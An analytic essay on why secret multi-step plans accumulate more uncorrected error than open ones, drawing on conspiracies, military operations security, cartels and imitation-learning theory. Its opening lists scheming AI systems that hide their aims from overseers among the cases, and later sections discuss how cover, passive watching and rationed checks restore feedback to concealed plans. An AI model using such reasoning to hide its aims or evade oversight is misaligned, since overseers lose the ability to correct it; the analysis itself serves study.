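# Why secret multi-step plans suffer more from compounding error than open ones

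## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A secret plan is one whose aim or existence the planners hide from people who could stop it. Examples include coups, surprise attacks, undercover investigations and surprise parties. One argument holds that secret plans suffer more than open ones from compounding error, which is the growth of total error, or of the chance of failure, as each step starts from the mistakes of earlier ones. People who plan in the open also make wrong predictions, but they can ask questions, run trials and change course when something seems wrong. People who plan in secret often cannot do these things without giving themselves away, so their early mistakes tend to go uncorrected while later steps build on them. The argument applies to soldiers, revolutionaries and scheming AI systems, which hide their real aims from the people responsible for them in order to pursue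 those aims.

### An office move, openly and in secret

Suppose a manager has to move an office in twelve steps: count the staff and their equipment, choose a building, sign the lease, draw a floor plan, order desks, run network cables, transfer the phone lines, book movers, label everything, pack, move, and hand back the old keys. Most of these steps depend on earlier ones. The floor plan depends on the headcount, the desk order on the floor plan, and the cable layout on where the desks will stand.

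Say the manager's staff list is out of date and shows 60 people instead of 68. In an open move, this mistake lasts perhaps a day. The manager pins up the floor plan, eight people complain that their names are missing, and the manager orders the right number of desks. Someone in accounts mentions that the big printer needs its own circuit. One team moves a week early as a trial, and the manager learns that the server cabinet does not fit in the lift.

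Suppose the manager expects some of the staff to oppose the move, and wants to keep it secret until they arrive at the new address on Monday morning. The manager can't pin up the floor plan, because questions about printers would start rumours, and can't hold a trial move, because that would reveal the plan. The manager therefore learns about the eight missing desks only on Monday, after the furniture, cables and room allocation have all been based on the wrong number. Even a correction the manager knows how to make risks exposing the move, because a supplier with a question about a changed order may ring the office and reach the wrong person.

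The manager can regain some information through cover, an innocent activity or explanation that lets planners act or learn things without discovery. The CIA's *Spy Glossary* similarly defines cover as a false identity or explanation that conceals someone's real intentions. A fire-safety inspection, for example, gives the manager a reason to count people and measure cupboards, but not to ask who needs to sit near whom. The inspection also adds work that can go wrong. The CIA's *Cover in Unconventional Ops* says planners must treat cover as an integral part of any clandestine operation, so a secret plan usually has more parts than the open plan it replaces.

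The secrecy penalty is the drop in a plan's chance of success when the same planner must carry it out in secret rather than openly. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, used the phrase "secrecy tax" for a similar idea in a 2006 essay, which History of Information reprints. He argued that fear of leaks makes secretive organizations cut back their internal communication.

### Feedback, and two meanings of "open"

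For a planner, feedback is information about the results of earlier steps that arrives in time to change later ones. The eight complaints about the floor plan are feedback. The same complaints on Monday morning come too late to change the desk order, but they may still help with whatever the manager does next.

Engineers use "feedback" for a loop in which two systems influence each other. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the opening chapter summary of an online companion to a control-engineering textbook, calls a system closed-loop when its parts connect in a cycle and open-loop when something breaks the cycle. A controller that measures the difference between the actual and desired results can correct it, even when conditions have changed. According to the summary, feedback can also make a system unstable if used badly, and it passes sensor noise into the system.

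Wang, Karnik and colleagues (2025), in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications*, call a planner closed-loop if it replans at least once using updated information, and open-loop if it never does. They had AI models plan for a robot arm that had to put objects in the right places. Only the robot moved anything in the scene, so the only surprises came from the planner's and the robot's own mistakes. Letting the model replan after a failed action still raised the share of trials in which every object reached its place, in all 12 combinations of model and task, although only 7 of the 12 differences were statistically significant. Replanning did not clearly reduce violations of the task's logical rules. A misplaced object could make an action fail and so trigger a new plan, but a move that broke a rule without failing did not trigger one.

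The claim is that secrecy pushes plans towards being open-loop, by making feedback scarcer, later or more dangerous to act on. An open-loop plan is one that is not revised in response to feedback, whether or not it is secret. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) classes the AI system HuggingGPT as open-loop. HuggingGPT fixes its whole sequence of tasks from the user's initial request and does not revise it, but nobody is hiding the plan. A secret plan can still be closed-loop, as when a detective tailing a suspect changes her route each day according to what she saw the day before.

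Missing feedback does the most harm when one mistake makes the next more likely, as can happen with robots that learn by copying an expert. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small error carries the robot into a situation the expert never demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some seemingly harmless control problems, the error of simple copying methods grows exponentially with the number of steps. More frequent feedback does not always help, however. Zeng and colleagues found that robots with very short memories often did best when they committed to a sequence of actions without looking again. Once the robots had enough memory, those that looked again most often did best. The claim therefore assumes a planner who can make good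 use of feedback.

### Exposure and execution error

A secret plan can fail through exposure, when someone who could stop it discovers it. This happens if a staff member sees the lease and the union gets an injunction. The plan can also fail through execution error, when its own steps go wrong, whether or not anyone finds out. For example, 68 people might arrive at 60 desks even though the plan stayed secret.

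Popular discussion of conspiracies tends to be about exposure, and so is the best-known mathematical model. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) assumes that a single leak ends a conspiracy and that each participant has a small probability p of leaking in any year. With N participants, the expected number of fatal leaks per year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the chance of exposure within t years is L = 1 − e^(−tφ). If 5,000 people each have a five-in-a-million chance of leaking per year, the chance of exposure reaches 50% after about 28 years. The formula includes the number of people and the time elapsed, but not the number of steps in the plan. It therefore leaves out failures caused by mistakes in carrying out a step, such as miscounting desks, which are the kind that the claim about compounding error concerns.

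The two kinds of failure affect each other. A planner who tells fewer people lowers the risk of a leak but also loses people who would have spotted mistakes. Mistakes also cause exposure, since a botched step leaves traces and repairing it may mean bringing in someone new. The economist Joseph Stiglitz described a similar circle among government officials in *On Liberty, the Right to Know, and Public Discourse* (1999). He argued that officials keep a secret by shrinking the group that makes decisions, which cuts out people with useful insights. The decisions then get worse, and the officials grow more defensive about their mistakes and shrink the group again. This is an insider's observation without measurements to support it, and his officials were mostly hiding things from voters, but the mechanism applies fairly well to plotters too.

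A simple tally of why secret plans failed will also understate how error-ridden they are. If the authorities break up a plan in its second month, it never reaches the step at which its bad assumptions would have ruined it, so historical records will list exposure as the cause of failure.

### A modest version and a strong one

The modest version of the claim is that secrecy makes a plan less reliable when the planner, steps, resources and opponents are the same. The strong version is that secret plans do worse overall than public ones. This is much harder to defend because a public plan gives opponents notice, so in real life the two kinds of plan don't face the same opposition.

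Invented numbers for the office move show how much the versions can differ. Suppose an open move has a 90% chance of getting through its own errors, but the staff, once warned, have a 50% chance of blocking it. It then succeeds 45% of the time. Suppose secrecy cuts the chance of getting through the errors to 65%, but there is an 85% chance that nobody finds out in time. The secret move then succeeds about 55% of the time. Secrecy makes the move much more likely to fail through its own errors, but it is still the manager's better choice.

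Stiglitz argues for openness but grants that a military attack may depend on surprise. The philosopher Karl Popper's claim that conspiracies rarely succeed is closer to the strong version, and supporting it would require some estimate of how the same people would have done had they acted openly.

### What the claim predicts

If secret plans suffer more from compounding error, the disadvantage of secrecy should grow with the number of dependent steps. This is more specific than the familiar point that hiding things takes money and attention, which a planner could spend once, at the start, whatever the length of the plan.

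Measuring "grow" takes some care. The table below shows an invented plan that succeeds only if every step does. Each step succeeds 99% of the time in the open and 97% of the time in secret.

| Dependent steps | Success in the open | Success in secret | Gap in percentage points | Open success ÷ secret success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 89% | 69% | 19 | 1.3 |
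| 50 | 61% | 22% | 39 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% | 13 | 59 |

The gap widens and then narrows, because very long plans mostly fail either way. The ratio keeps rising, so it is the better measure. If secrecy reduced the overall chance of success by a fixed proportion, say a tenth, the ratio would be the same in every row. These numbers assume the mild case, in which secrecy adds the same risk at each step. If mistakes carry over, the twelfth step in secret is riskier than the second, and the ratio rises faster.

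A robotics experiment has the right design for testing this, although it varied feedback rather than openness. In *VLCP*, Naouali, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write control programs for a simulated robot arm on 57 tasks. In one condition the model looked at the scene about ten times per task and rewrote its program each time. In the other it wrote one program at the start and ran it to the end. The revising version completed 20 tasks and the one-shot version completed 2. The revising version completed 6 of 10 simple picking tasks against 1 for the one-shot version, 10 of 30 tasks in the kitchen scenes against 1, and 4 of 17 in the living-room scenes, which the paper describes as long-horizon, against 0. The gap in success rates shrank from 50 percentage points to 30 to 24, while the ratio rose from six to ten and was then undefined because the one-shot version had no successes.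 I would not rely on these trends, since one lucky success for the one-shot version would change the ratios a lot and the scenes differ in more than length.

The prediction is also hard to test on secrecy itself, because longer plans usually take more time and more people, and in Grimes's formula both raise the risk of exposure. Longer secret plans could therefore do worse because of exposure rather than uncorrected mistakes. A fair test has to hold the number of people and the duration roughly constant, or measure how often undiscovered plans go wrong. If secrecy harmed short and long plans equally, or harmed long plans more only through leaks, the claim would be wrong.

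### Machiavelli on conspiracies

Niccolò Machiavelli described many of these ideas five centuries ago. In the sixth chapter of the third book of his *Discourses on Livy*, titled *Of Conspiracies* in the Standard Ebooks edition, he finds danger before, during and after a conspiracy. The danger afterwards is revenge, but he thinks the gravest danger is exposure beforehand, when accomplices talk or someone guesses. Scaevinus, who had joined Piso's plot against the emperor Nero, made his will, freed his slaves, and told a freedman to sharpen an old dagger and get bandages ready. These preparations were sensible, but they revealed the plot to the freedman.

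Machiavelli's main warning about carrying out a conspiracy is against changing the plan at the last moment. His example is the Pazzi conspiracy of 1478 against Lorenzo and Giuliano de' Medici, the leading men of Florence. More than fifty people knew of the plot and it stayed secret until the attack, but it failed through execution error. The conspirators meant to kill both brothers at a banquet, then learned that Giuliano would not be there and decided to strike in the cathedral during Mass instead. One of the chosen killers refused to do it in a church. The others had to reassign the parts, the replacements had no time to prepare, and Lorenzo escaped.

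Machiavelli concludes that it is better to stick to a plan with known flaws than to alter it in a hurry. He objects to the hurry rather than to feedback, since "when time is given you may manage as you please." The Pazzi got feedback when they found out about the banquet, but they had no time to work out a new plan or practise it, and fifty people with a deadly secret could presumably not wait long for another chance. Secret plotters can sometimes do better just by watching. On the morning of Caesar's murder, some of the conspirators feared that a man deep in conversation with him was betraying them. They nearly attacked early, but saw that Caesar looked no different when the talk ended and kept to the plan.

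Machiavelli advises conspirators to avoid exposure by telling accomplices only at the moment of action. Nelematus of Epirus, for example, gathered his friends in his house, had the doors shut, and threatened to hand them over to the tyrant unless they joined him at once. They did, and the plot succeeded. This advice is hard to reconcile with Machiavelli's own demand that each man be ready to do the exact thing entrusted to him, because people who learn of a plot just before it begins cannot rehearse it. I suspect the advice works in his examples because those plots are so short. He thinks a conspiracy against two rulers is almost hopeless, since the killers must act in different places at the same time. That fits the prediction about length and coordination, but he picked his cases to teach a lesson, and he could not count plots that nobody noticed.

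His general verdict that many people plan conspiracies and few succeed supports the strong version less than it seems to, because many of his conspirators could not have won in the open either. He notes that few men have the power to make open war on a prince, while anyone can conspire against one.

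## How errors build up over many steps and how feedback contains them

Errors build up much faster in some plans than in others, whether or not the plans are secret. In the simplest case, used in the earlier table of open and secret success rates, a single failed step ends the plan. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ, so twenty steps at 97% each give 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

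Suppose the planner now checks each step and repairs 80% of the errors before the next step begins. The chance of an unrepaired error falls from 3% to 0.6% per step, and the 20-step plan succeeds about 89% of the time (0.994²⁰). With the same checks, a 100-step plan would succeed about 55% of the time, roughly the same as a 20-step plan without them.

The formula treats errors as independent, but real errors often have a common cause. If all twenty steps rest on a single assumption that has a 3% chance of being wrong, and nothing else can go wrong, the plan succeeds 97% of the time rather than 54%. The error rate can also change as a task goes on, so anyone measuring it in language-model agents has to check whether it does.

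A bigger limitation is that in this model the first unrepaired mistake ends the plan, so no later step can build on it. Most real plans continue after such a mistake. The manager who ordered eight desks too few carries on with the office move and lays cables for the wrong number of desks.

### Errors that carry over

A simple model of drift captures this:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x(t) is how far off course the plan is after t steps, starting from zero. The noise is a new random error at each step, with an average of zero and a variance (average square) of s². Each step multiplies the existing error by a. With a = 0.9, the existing error shrinks by a tenth per step. With a = 1, it stays the same size, as when someone strays from a path in fog and keeps walking parallel to it. With a = 1.1, it grows by a tenth per step.

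Each step multiplies the old error by a, so without correction the variance after n steps is s² × (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a²ⁿ⁻²). If a planner sees x(t) exactly and cancels it at every step, only the newest error remains and the variance stays at s². The table gives the variance after 20 steps, including for a planner who corrects only after steps 5, 10 and 15.

| Existing errors | Never corrected | Corrected every fifth step | Corrected every step |
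| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fade (a = 0.9) | 5.2s² | 3.4s² | s² |
| Persist (a = 1) | 20s² | 5s² | s² |
| Grow (a = 1.1) | 211s² | 7.6s² | s² |

A planner who gives up feedback loses far more accuracy in an environment where errors grow than in one where they fade. Over 20 steps, correcting at every step cuts the variance by a factor of about 5 when errors fade (a = 0.9) and by a factor of 211 when they grow (a = 1.1). Without correction, extending the plan from 20 steps to 40 hardly changes the variance when a = 0.9, doubles it when a = 1, and multiplies it by 46 when a = 1.1.

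In the unstable case, even occasional feedback helps a lot: correcting every fifth step cuts the error variance from 211s² to 7.6s². Too little feedback won't contain the error, though, and control theorists have worked out the minimum rate of information needed to stabilize an unstable system.

Plans among people presumably include all of these situations. The effect of a late delivery may fade if the schedule has slack, while a misunderstanding with an ally may grow as each side reacts to the other.

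### Learning only from an expert's successes

Some of the most detailed mathematics of compounding error comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's actions. The most basic method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee on such a program's performance worsens with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the task.

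Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a short informal derivation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. Suppose the program picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, and after its first mistake fails at every remaining step. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and ruins H − t + 1 steps, where H is the horizon. Multiplying these and summing over all t gives an expected loss of at most about εH². One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps it can ruin.

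With ε = 3%, such a program loses about 5 steps out of 20 on average, and about 17 out of 40. If each mistake ruined only its own step, the program would lose 0.6 and 1.2 steps. At smaller error rates, such as 0.1%, doubling the program's length almost exactly quadruples the number of steps it loses. These figures count ruined steps, not the chance that the whole plan succeeds, so they describe plans that can partly fail.

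*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes a remedy called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). The program first learns from an expert's runs. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation it got into, including those caused by its mistakes. The program trains again on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats.

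Ross and colleagues tried this on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Programs trained only on a human expert's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of data per round, the program never fell off. In a *Super Mario Bros.* simulator, the program trained only on an expert's recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The expert there, a planning algorithm, always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings contained no examples of getting unstuck.

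All of these programs saw the current state of the game several times a second, but the cloned ones had not been trained on the situations their own mistakes led to. DAgger adds that training, so it is closer to a rehearsal, or to the manager's trial move, than to better information about the current state.

### Recoverability

Ross and colleagues prove that a program does worse than the expert by at most uTε. Here T is the number of steps in the task, ε is the program's error rate in the situations it actually gets into, and u is the most harm one wrong action can do over the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger finds a program that nearly satisfies this bound. If u stays small however long the task is, the gap between program and expert grows at most in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as T and the bound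 is T²ε again.

The condition that u be small is what researchers call recoverability. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define it as a single number:

μ = max over x, a and h of [Q*(x, expert's action) − Q*(x, a)]₊

Q*(x, a) is the total reward the expert would collect from step h onwards if the first action in situation x were a. The subscript plus sign means negative differences count as zero. μ is small on a wide flat road, where a driver who drifts towards the verge can steer back within a second or two, but very large on a cliff road.

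*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) adds a middle case, in which the expert needs k steps to get back on course. DAgger's performance gap to the expert is then of order kTε, while behaviour cloning's can still reach T²ε. When recovery is impossible, the gap can reach T²ε for every method in the comparison. In *How to Guide Your Learner*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out that recoverability often fails in risk-sensitive settings, because it requires every bad action to do only limited damage. The kart game made recovery unusually easy by putting the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall.

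Ross and Bagnell had shown that behaviour cloning can suffer a quadratic loss, but not whether a better method could avoid it. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can, even one that consults the expert throughout. For tasks with |S| possible situations, H steps and N runs of experience, every method has an expected loss of at least about |S|H²/N on some problem. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, so consulting the expert throughout does not improve the worst-case rate.

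A follow-up paper, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021), gives the intuition. At each step, the learner has about a |S|/N chance of reaching a situation where it has never seen the expert act. It then has to guess, and in the worst-case problem it can't recover from a wrong guess. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is therefore about |S|t/N, and summing this over H steps gives a total error that grows with H².

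The same work shows that the loss grows only as H^1.5 if the learner knows in advance how the environment responds to every action. A driver who has left the road can then work out how to get back onto it, even without having seen anyone do it. An accurate model of the environment can therefore replace some of the missing feedback. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that a version of DAgger in which the expert annotates whole runs needs no more data than cloning, even without recoverability.

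More recent results are more favorable to learners that have only recordings of the expert. Foster and colleagues study a learner that applies the same rule at every step and is flexible enough to represent the expert's rule exactly. They train it to minimize logarithmic loss, a standard measure that penalizes confident wrong predictions. With a deterministic expert, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the number of steps when each step carries its own reward, and does not grow when the total reward is capped. Access to the expert during training cannot improve on this without further assumptions. In a simulated walking task, the learner's shortfall stayed about the same as the task got longer.

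Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that interaction still matters when the learner is too simple to represent the expert's rule. If the learner can still represent the expert's value function, a score for how well things will turn out after each action, it can learn to do nearly as well as the expert by questioning the expert during its own attempts. They prove that recordings of the expert alone are not enough in general. In their experiments, the interactive approach had the largest advantage over other methods when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the expert's.

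Someone planning a coup or an office move has no expert whose every decision they can copy, so the optimistic result for faithful copiers is probably of little relevance to such plans. The results about recovering from one's own mistakes seem more relevant.

### When correcting makes things worse

Feedback can also create errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that error can grow exponentially even in strongly stable environments, where any disturbance dies away exponentially both when nobody intervenes and when the expert is in control. In the drift model, this corresponds to *a* below 1.

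In the proof, the learner faces two possible environments, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own environment stable but would destabilize the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell which environment is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy the expert. A smooth, simple rule that copies the expert well enough has to destabilize one of the environments, where small errors then grow exponentially.

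In the drift model, a mistaken correction can make errors grow. Suppose a = 0.9 and the planner observes the error perfectly and tries to remove a fifth of it at each step, but misunderstands the controls and pushes the wrong way. The surviving share becomes 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, and the variance after 20 steps is 211s², compared with 5.2s² without the correction.

In a simulation of the paper's hard example, applying no control or random control at first produced larger errors than the trained programs did. But those errors never accumulated, and both approaches eventually did better than every trained program. Applying no control is no longer safe if the environment itself may be unstable, and the paper proves that in that case no method relying only on recordings of the expert can rule out exponential error. Suitably varied recordings can avoid the problem.

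Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, found a way around each difficulty. The first is action chunking, in which a robot plans a short sequence of actions and carries it out without using new observations. They assume that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a factor ρ < 1 per step, up to a constant, so ρ corresponds to a in the drift model. A long enough sequence lets the environment damp the robot's errors before the robot reacts to them, which prevents exponential growth.

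When the environment is less forgiving, researchers add random noise to some of the expert's actions. The recordings then show the expert recovering from small deviations, and an ordinary cloning method can learn to do the same. On one simulated running task, this approach performed as well as methods that repeatedly go back to the expert. Demonstrations recorded with added noise can therefore replace some of the expert's corrections.

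Robots may also do well with long uncorrected sequences for a reason that has little to do with stability. Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that robots with very short memories often do best this way, and they attribute most of the benefit to the human demonstrations. People remember what they have just done when they pause or line up a part twice before inserting it. A robot that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell how long it has paused or how many times it has lined up the part. If it replans at every step, it may hover and realign until time runs out, while a committed sequence carries it through to the insertion.

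To test this, the researchers replaced the human demonstrators with scripts that did not depend on memory. Replanning at every step then worked best on all four simulated tasks. When they added pauses and repeated alignments to the script for a furniture-assembly task, longer sequences regained their advantage. With only 100 demonstrations, though, even robots copying the memoryless script did best when they carried out four actions at a time, so compounding error seems to help explain the advantage of longer sequences when training data are scarce. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with pauses, long-memory robots that replanned after at most three actions succeeded 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the best short-memory robots, which carried out six actions at a time and succeeded 90.6% of the time.

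### Accuracy, timing and use

Feedback contains errors only if it is accurate, arrives in time and reaches someone who can use it. In the drift model, suppose the planner's readings of x(t) contain random errors with variance r², and the planner corrects in full as if the readings were exact. The variance is then s² + a²r². With a = 0.9, correcting this way over 20 steps is worse than never correcting if a typical reading error is more than about 2.3 times the size of a typical step error. With a = 1.1, the threshold is about 13 times. Inaccurate readings are therefore much more useful in an unstable environment. A planner who knows how unreliable the readings are can avoid most of the harm by correcting less.

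Late information can be worse than none. Suppose a = 1 and the planner tries to cancel the full error in each reading, but the readings, though exact, are two steps old. A single error appears in three readings before the first correction shows up, so the planner corrects it three times and ends up twice as far off in the opposite direction. This overshoot then causes a larger one back the other way. After 20 steps the variance is 504s², compared with 20s² for a planner who does nothing. A planner who keeps track of the corrections already under way can hold the variance to 3s² with the same old readings, so much of the damage comes from how the planner handles the delay rather than from the delay itself.

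Old observations can even help robots that copy people. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, studied 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's current action better than the current observation did, which fits with people reacting after a delay. Robots that chose a new action at every step, but from an old observation, did at least as well as robots that carried out whole sequences of actions. An old observation is also less affected by the robot's latest mistakes.

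Delay alone did not explain the benefit of chunking in every setting. A program that learns a whole sequence learns to act on observations of many ages, and Lazzati and colleagues argue that this makes it behave like several programs combined, which are usually more robust than any one of them. Choosing the age of the observation at random at each step worked as well as ordinary chunking in all their simulated and real tasks. The robots worked on tabletops where little else moved, so they may not tolerate old information as well in environments that change while the planner is waiting.

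Even accurate and prompt information can fail to help. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added small errors to the actions of simulated robots on twelve tasks and measured whether the resulting deviations grew or shrank. The robots either carried on with their planned actions regardless or replanned at every step. With planned actions, most of the measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify, but among the rest, growth was more common than shrinkage. In human demonstrations, the median growth rate implies that a deviation grows over 24 steps by about a quarter when picking up a can and by about half when fitting a nut over a peg, a more precise task.

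These measurements cast doubt on the assumption that a robot's surroundings will damp its errors if it carries on without replanning. Replanning, however, rarely turned clear growth in errors into clear shrinkage. The robots had up-to-date observations, but they had learned from successful runs, which contain few examples of getting back on course. Goyal therefore recommends training robots explicitly on the deviations they will need to correct. For people, the nearest equivalents are rehearsals and small-scale trials, in which mistakes happen while they are still easy to fix.

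## What secrecy removes from a plan's feedback

A secret planner gives up rehearsals and small trials early, because other people can see them. Secrecy also interferes with the rest of the correction cycle, from first checking conditions to keeping records for next time. Each step is usually still possible but riskier, so the planner takes it later, less often or with fewer people.

### From the first look to the final record

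When planners first study the conditions they will face, secrecy limits what they can ask more than what they can observe. A company preparing a surprise bid for a rival can read the rival's published accounts, but it can't ask the rival's managers which customers are about to leave.

Secrecy also limits rehearsal. Friends planning a surprise party can't try out the music in the guest of honour's living room. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, a chapter of a US Army newsletter, compares six ways to rehearse an operation. A full dress rehearsal involves every soldier and system, if possible on similar ground and at the same time of day. It gives participants the most detailed understanding of the mission, but the enemy is certain to notice such a large movement. A rehearsal for leaders only is less conspicuous. A talk-through over a scale model or a map needs even less movement,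 although a cluster of commanders' vehicles can still give it away. Rehearsing by radio lets everyone stay put, but the enemy may be listening. Units can use wire instead, but they then lose the main advantage of a radio rehearsal, which is testing the radios.

Secrecy keeps planners from asking outsiders to criticize the plan. The people who know its weak points best are often the ones who would oppose it. The accountants who will try to avoid a surprise tax could point out its loopholes, for example, but the minister preparing it can't ask them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operations Security* (2016), the US military's doctrine on keeping operations secret, recommends a partial substitute called a red team, a group of insiders who question assumptions and imagine how the adversary will respond. A red team can catch some errors that the planners miss because of their habits of thought,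 but each member is one more person who knows the plan.

Once the plan is under way, participants need to report to each other. Workers secretly organizing a strike may not dare to write in a work email that the night shift has changed its mind. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* (Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen, 2020) describes an experiment on how people's messages change when they have something to hide. Groups of three people played competing companies and set prices for at least 25 rounds. From the second round on, they could chat for a minute before each decision. Their joint profit was highest if they all charged nine, but if each company pursued only its own profit in a single round, they would all charge three.

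In 23 of the groups, fixing prices carried no penalty. The players discussed prices openly and kept almost perfectly to a price of nine. In another 50 groups, a fourth player acted as the competition authority. This player could read the chats and impose fines after a random inspection, which had a 10% chance in each round, or after one of the companies confessed. Players in these groups named specific prices less often, and fewer groups managed to coordinate. Andres and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the total effect on prices to the loss of explicit messages. Most of the effect therefore came through other channels, presumably including deterrence. Even that fifth includes more than lost feedback, because some of the missing messages would have proposed an agreement rather than reported on how it was going.

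A planner who learns of a mistake still has to change course, and other people may notice the change. A company that secretly intends to close a factory may have to keep ordering raw materials it will never use, because cancelling the order would alarm the workforce. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a change of procedure may alert an adversary that an operation is starting. They describe contrasts, or differences between an organization's usual and current behaviour, as the most reliable means of detection. Even a measure meant to protect the secret can create a contrast, as when an army camouflages buildings it had always left in plain view.

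Honest records help with later steps and with the next plan. An official who disguises a project's spending in the accounts can't use those accounts a year later to find out why it ran over budget. Large organizations with secure archives lose less of this information than small groups of plotters. US commanders, for instance, send their lessons on operations security to a shared military database. Plotters who write nothing down must rely on memory, and if one of them is caught or leaves, the group loses that person's experience.

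### Watching, testing and correcting

Passive observation collects information that would be there anyway. Tests, messages and corrections change something in the world, and other people may notice.

Lo and Bloch (2026) model this distinction mathematically in *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*. Alice wants to detect a change in a communication channel as soon as possible, while an eavesdropper, Eve, looks for signs that Alice is probing it. At each moment Alice either takes an innocent action or sends a probe. If the innocent action already tells her something about the change, she can keep learning without giving Eve anything to detect. Lo and Bloch set this case aside as too easy and study the one in which only probes are informative. To stay hidden, Alice then has to probe so sparingly that, when she can tolerate very few false alarms, the probes only slightly shorten her average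 delay in detecting the change. Otherwise she relies on what she knew at the start about when the change was likely to come.

Bash, Gagatsos and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental limits of quantum-secure covert optical sensing*, call passive observation the most effective way for an optical sensor to stay hidden, since the sensor only collects light that is already there. But if the scene is out of sight or too dim, the sensor has to send out its own light, which an adversary might detect.

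Planners can learn about existing conditions by watching, but watching seldom shows them how people will react to a plan they haven't seen. The office manager can measure the lift in the new building without telling anyone, but won't hear the complaint about the printer until someone in accounts has seen the floor plan.

Messages are often the most dangerous of the active steps, because the messages that coordinate a plan are also evidence against it. According to *Detecting Cartels*, antitrust authorities can mostly prosecute only companies that communicated directly, not those that reached high prices through an unspoken understanding.

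Correcting an error takes action, even if the planner learned of it through passive observation. In the drift model of the previous section, a planner may know exactly how far off course the plan is and still not correct it, because the correction would be visible. This does little harm if errors fade by themselves, but a great deal if they grow. Secrecy can therefore seriously harm even planners who have all the information they need.

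Secret planners can watch one extra source of feedback, the behaviour of the people they are hiding from. The Joint Chiefs advise commanders to monitor the adversary's reactions to judge whether their secrecy measures are working, and count a lack of reaction as a good sign. This sign is fairly weak, because an opponent who has discovered a plan may have good reason to hide that they know.

### Cover as a source of feedback

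Cover can make an active step look innocent, and the cover may be a real activity that also serves the plan. An army can measure how long its ships take to load during an annual exercise. A thief who takes a job as a cleaner learns the guards' routine while working, and can open a door to find out whether it sticks.

In the 1990s, the companies that secretly fixed the price of citric acid held their meetings around those of their trade association, usually on the evening before. The association also collected each member's sales figures every month and sent them to the others, so each company could check whether a partner was selling more than its agreed share. The association's cover thus restored two kinds of feedback that secrecy had removed, a place to talk and a regular measurement of results.

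Information gathered under cover is incomplete, though, because people respond to the cover story rather than to the plan, as with the office manager's fire-safety inspection. The timing of the cover activity also limits what it can test. An annual exercise held in September can't test a change made that November. An activity invented for the occasion is less useful than one that has gone on for years, because its sudden appearance is the kind of contrast the Joint Chiefs warn about.

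### A model of checks, exposure and opposition

All of this amounts to putting a price on checks, which a simple model can show. Take the plan of 20 steps from the previous section, with a 3% chance of error at each step and a check that repairs 80% of errors. Now suppose that each check also carries a chance d of exposure, and that exposure ends the plan. The chance of getting through one step is then:

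without a check: 0.97

with a check: 0.994 × (1 − d)

Checking helps when d is below 1 − 0.97/0.994, or about 2.4%. Because every step in this model is alike, the best secret plan checks either every step or none.

At d = 1%, the best secret plan includes a check at every step and succeeds 73% of the time. The same plan succeeds 89% of the time in public if nobody opposes it, and 54% of the time without checks. The secrecy penalty is therefore 16 percentage points. The secret plan ends in exposure about 17% of the time and in an unrepaired error about 10% of the time. The public plan ends in an unrepaired error slightly more often, 11% of the time, because exposure stops some secret plans before they can go wrong. At d = 3%, the planner stops checking, and every failure is an execution error. In both cases the penalty comes from the risk of exposure that checks carry, and the planner's response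 to that risk determines which kind of failure is recorded.

The public plan has had no opponents so far. Suppose they stop it with probability q at each step. Its chance of getting through a step is then 0.994 × (1 − q), the same formula with q in place of d, so at q = 1% its overall chance of success also falls to 73%. If q is higher than that, the secret plan is more likely to succeed. The last column of the table gives the level of opposition at which the public plan does only as well as the best secret one.

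| Exposure risk per check (d) | Secret, checking every step | Secret, never checking | Opposition per step (q) at which the public plan ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 80% | 54% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 73% | 54% | 1% |
| 2% | 59% | 54% | 2% |
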